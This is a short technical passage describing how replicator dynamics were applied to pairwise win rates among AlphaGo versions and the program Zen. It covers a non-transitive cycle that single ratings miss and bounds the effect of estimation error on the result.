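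*A Generalised Method* applies replicator dynamics to versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Since Go has two players, the table only needs the win rates for each pair of versions. The strongest version took over the population from every mixed start in the comparisons that included it. But two weaker versions formed a cycle with Zen, an older commercial program. One version usually beat the other, which usually beat Zen, which usually beat the first. A rating system that gives each program a single number can't represent such a cycle.

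The estimated win rates were rough. In one comparison of three AlphaGo versions, each pair had played between 63 and 133 games. With 78% confidence, all the estimates were within 15 percentage points of the true win rates. By the 2ε lemma, switching away from the version that took over could therefore raise a player's chance of winning by at most 30 percentage points.
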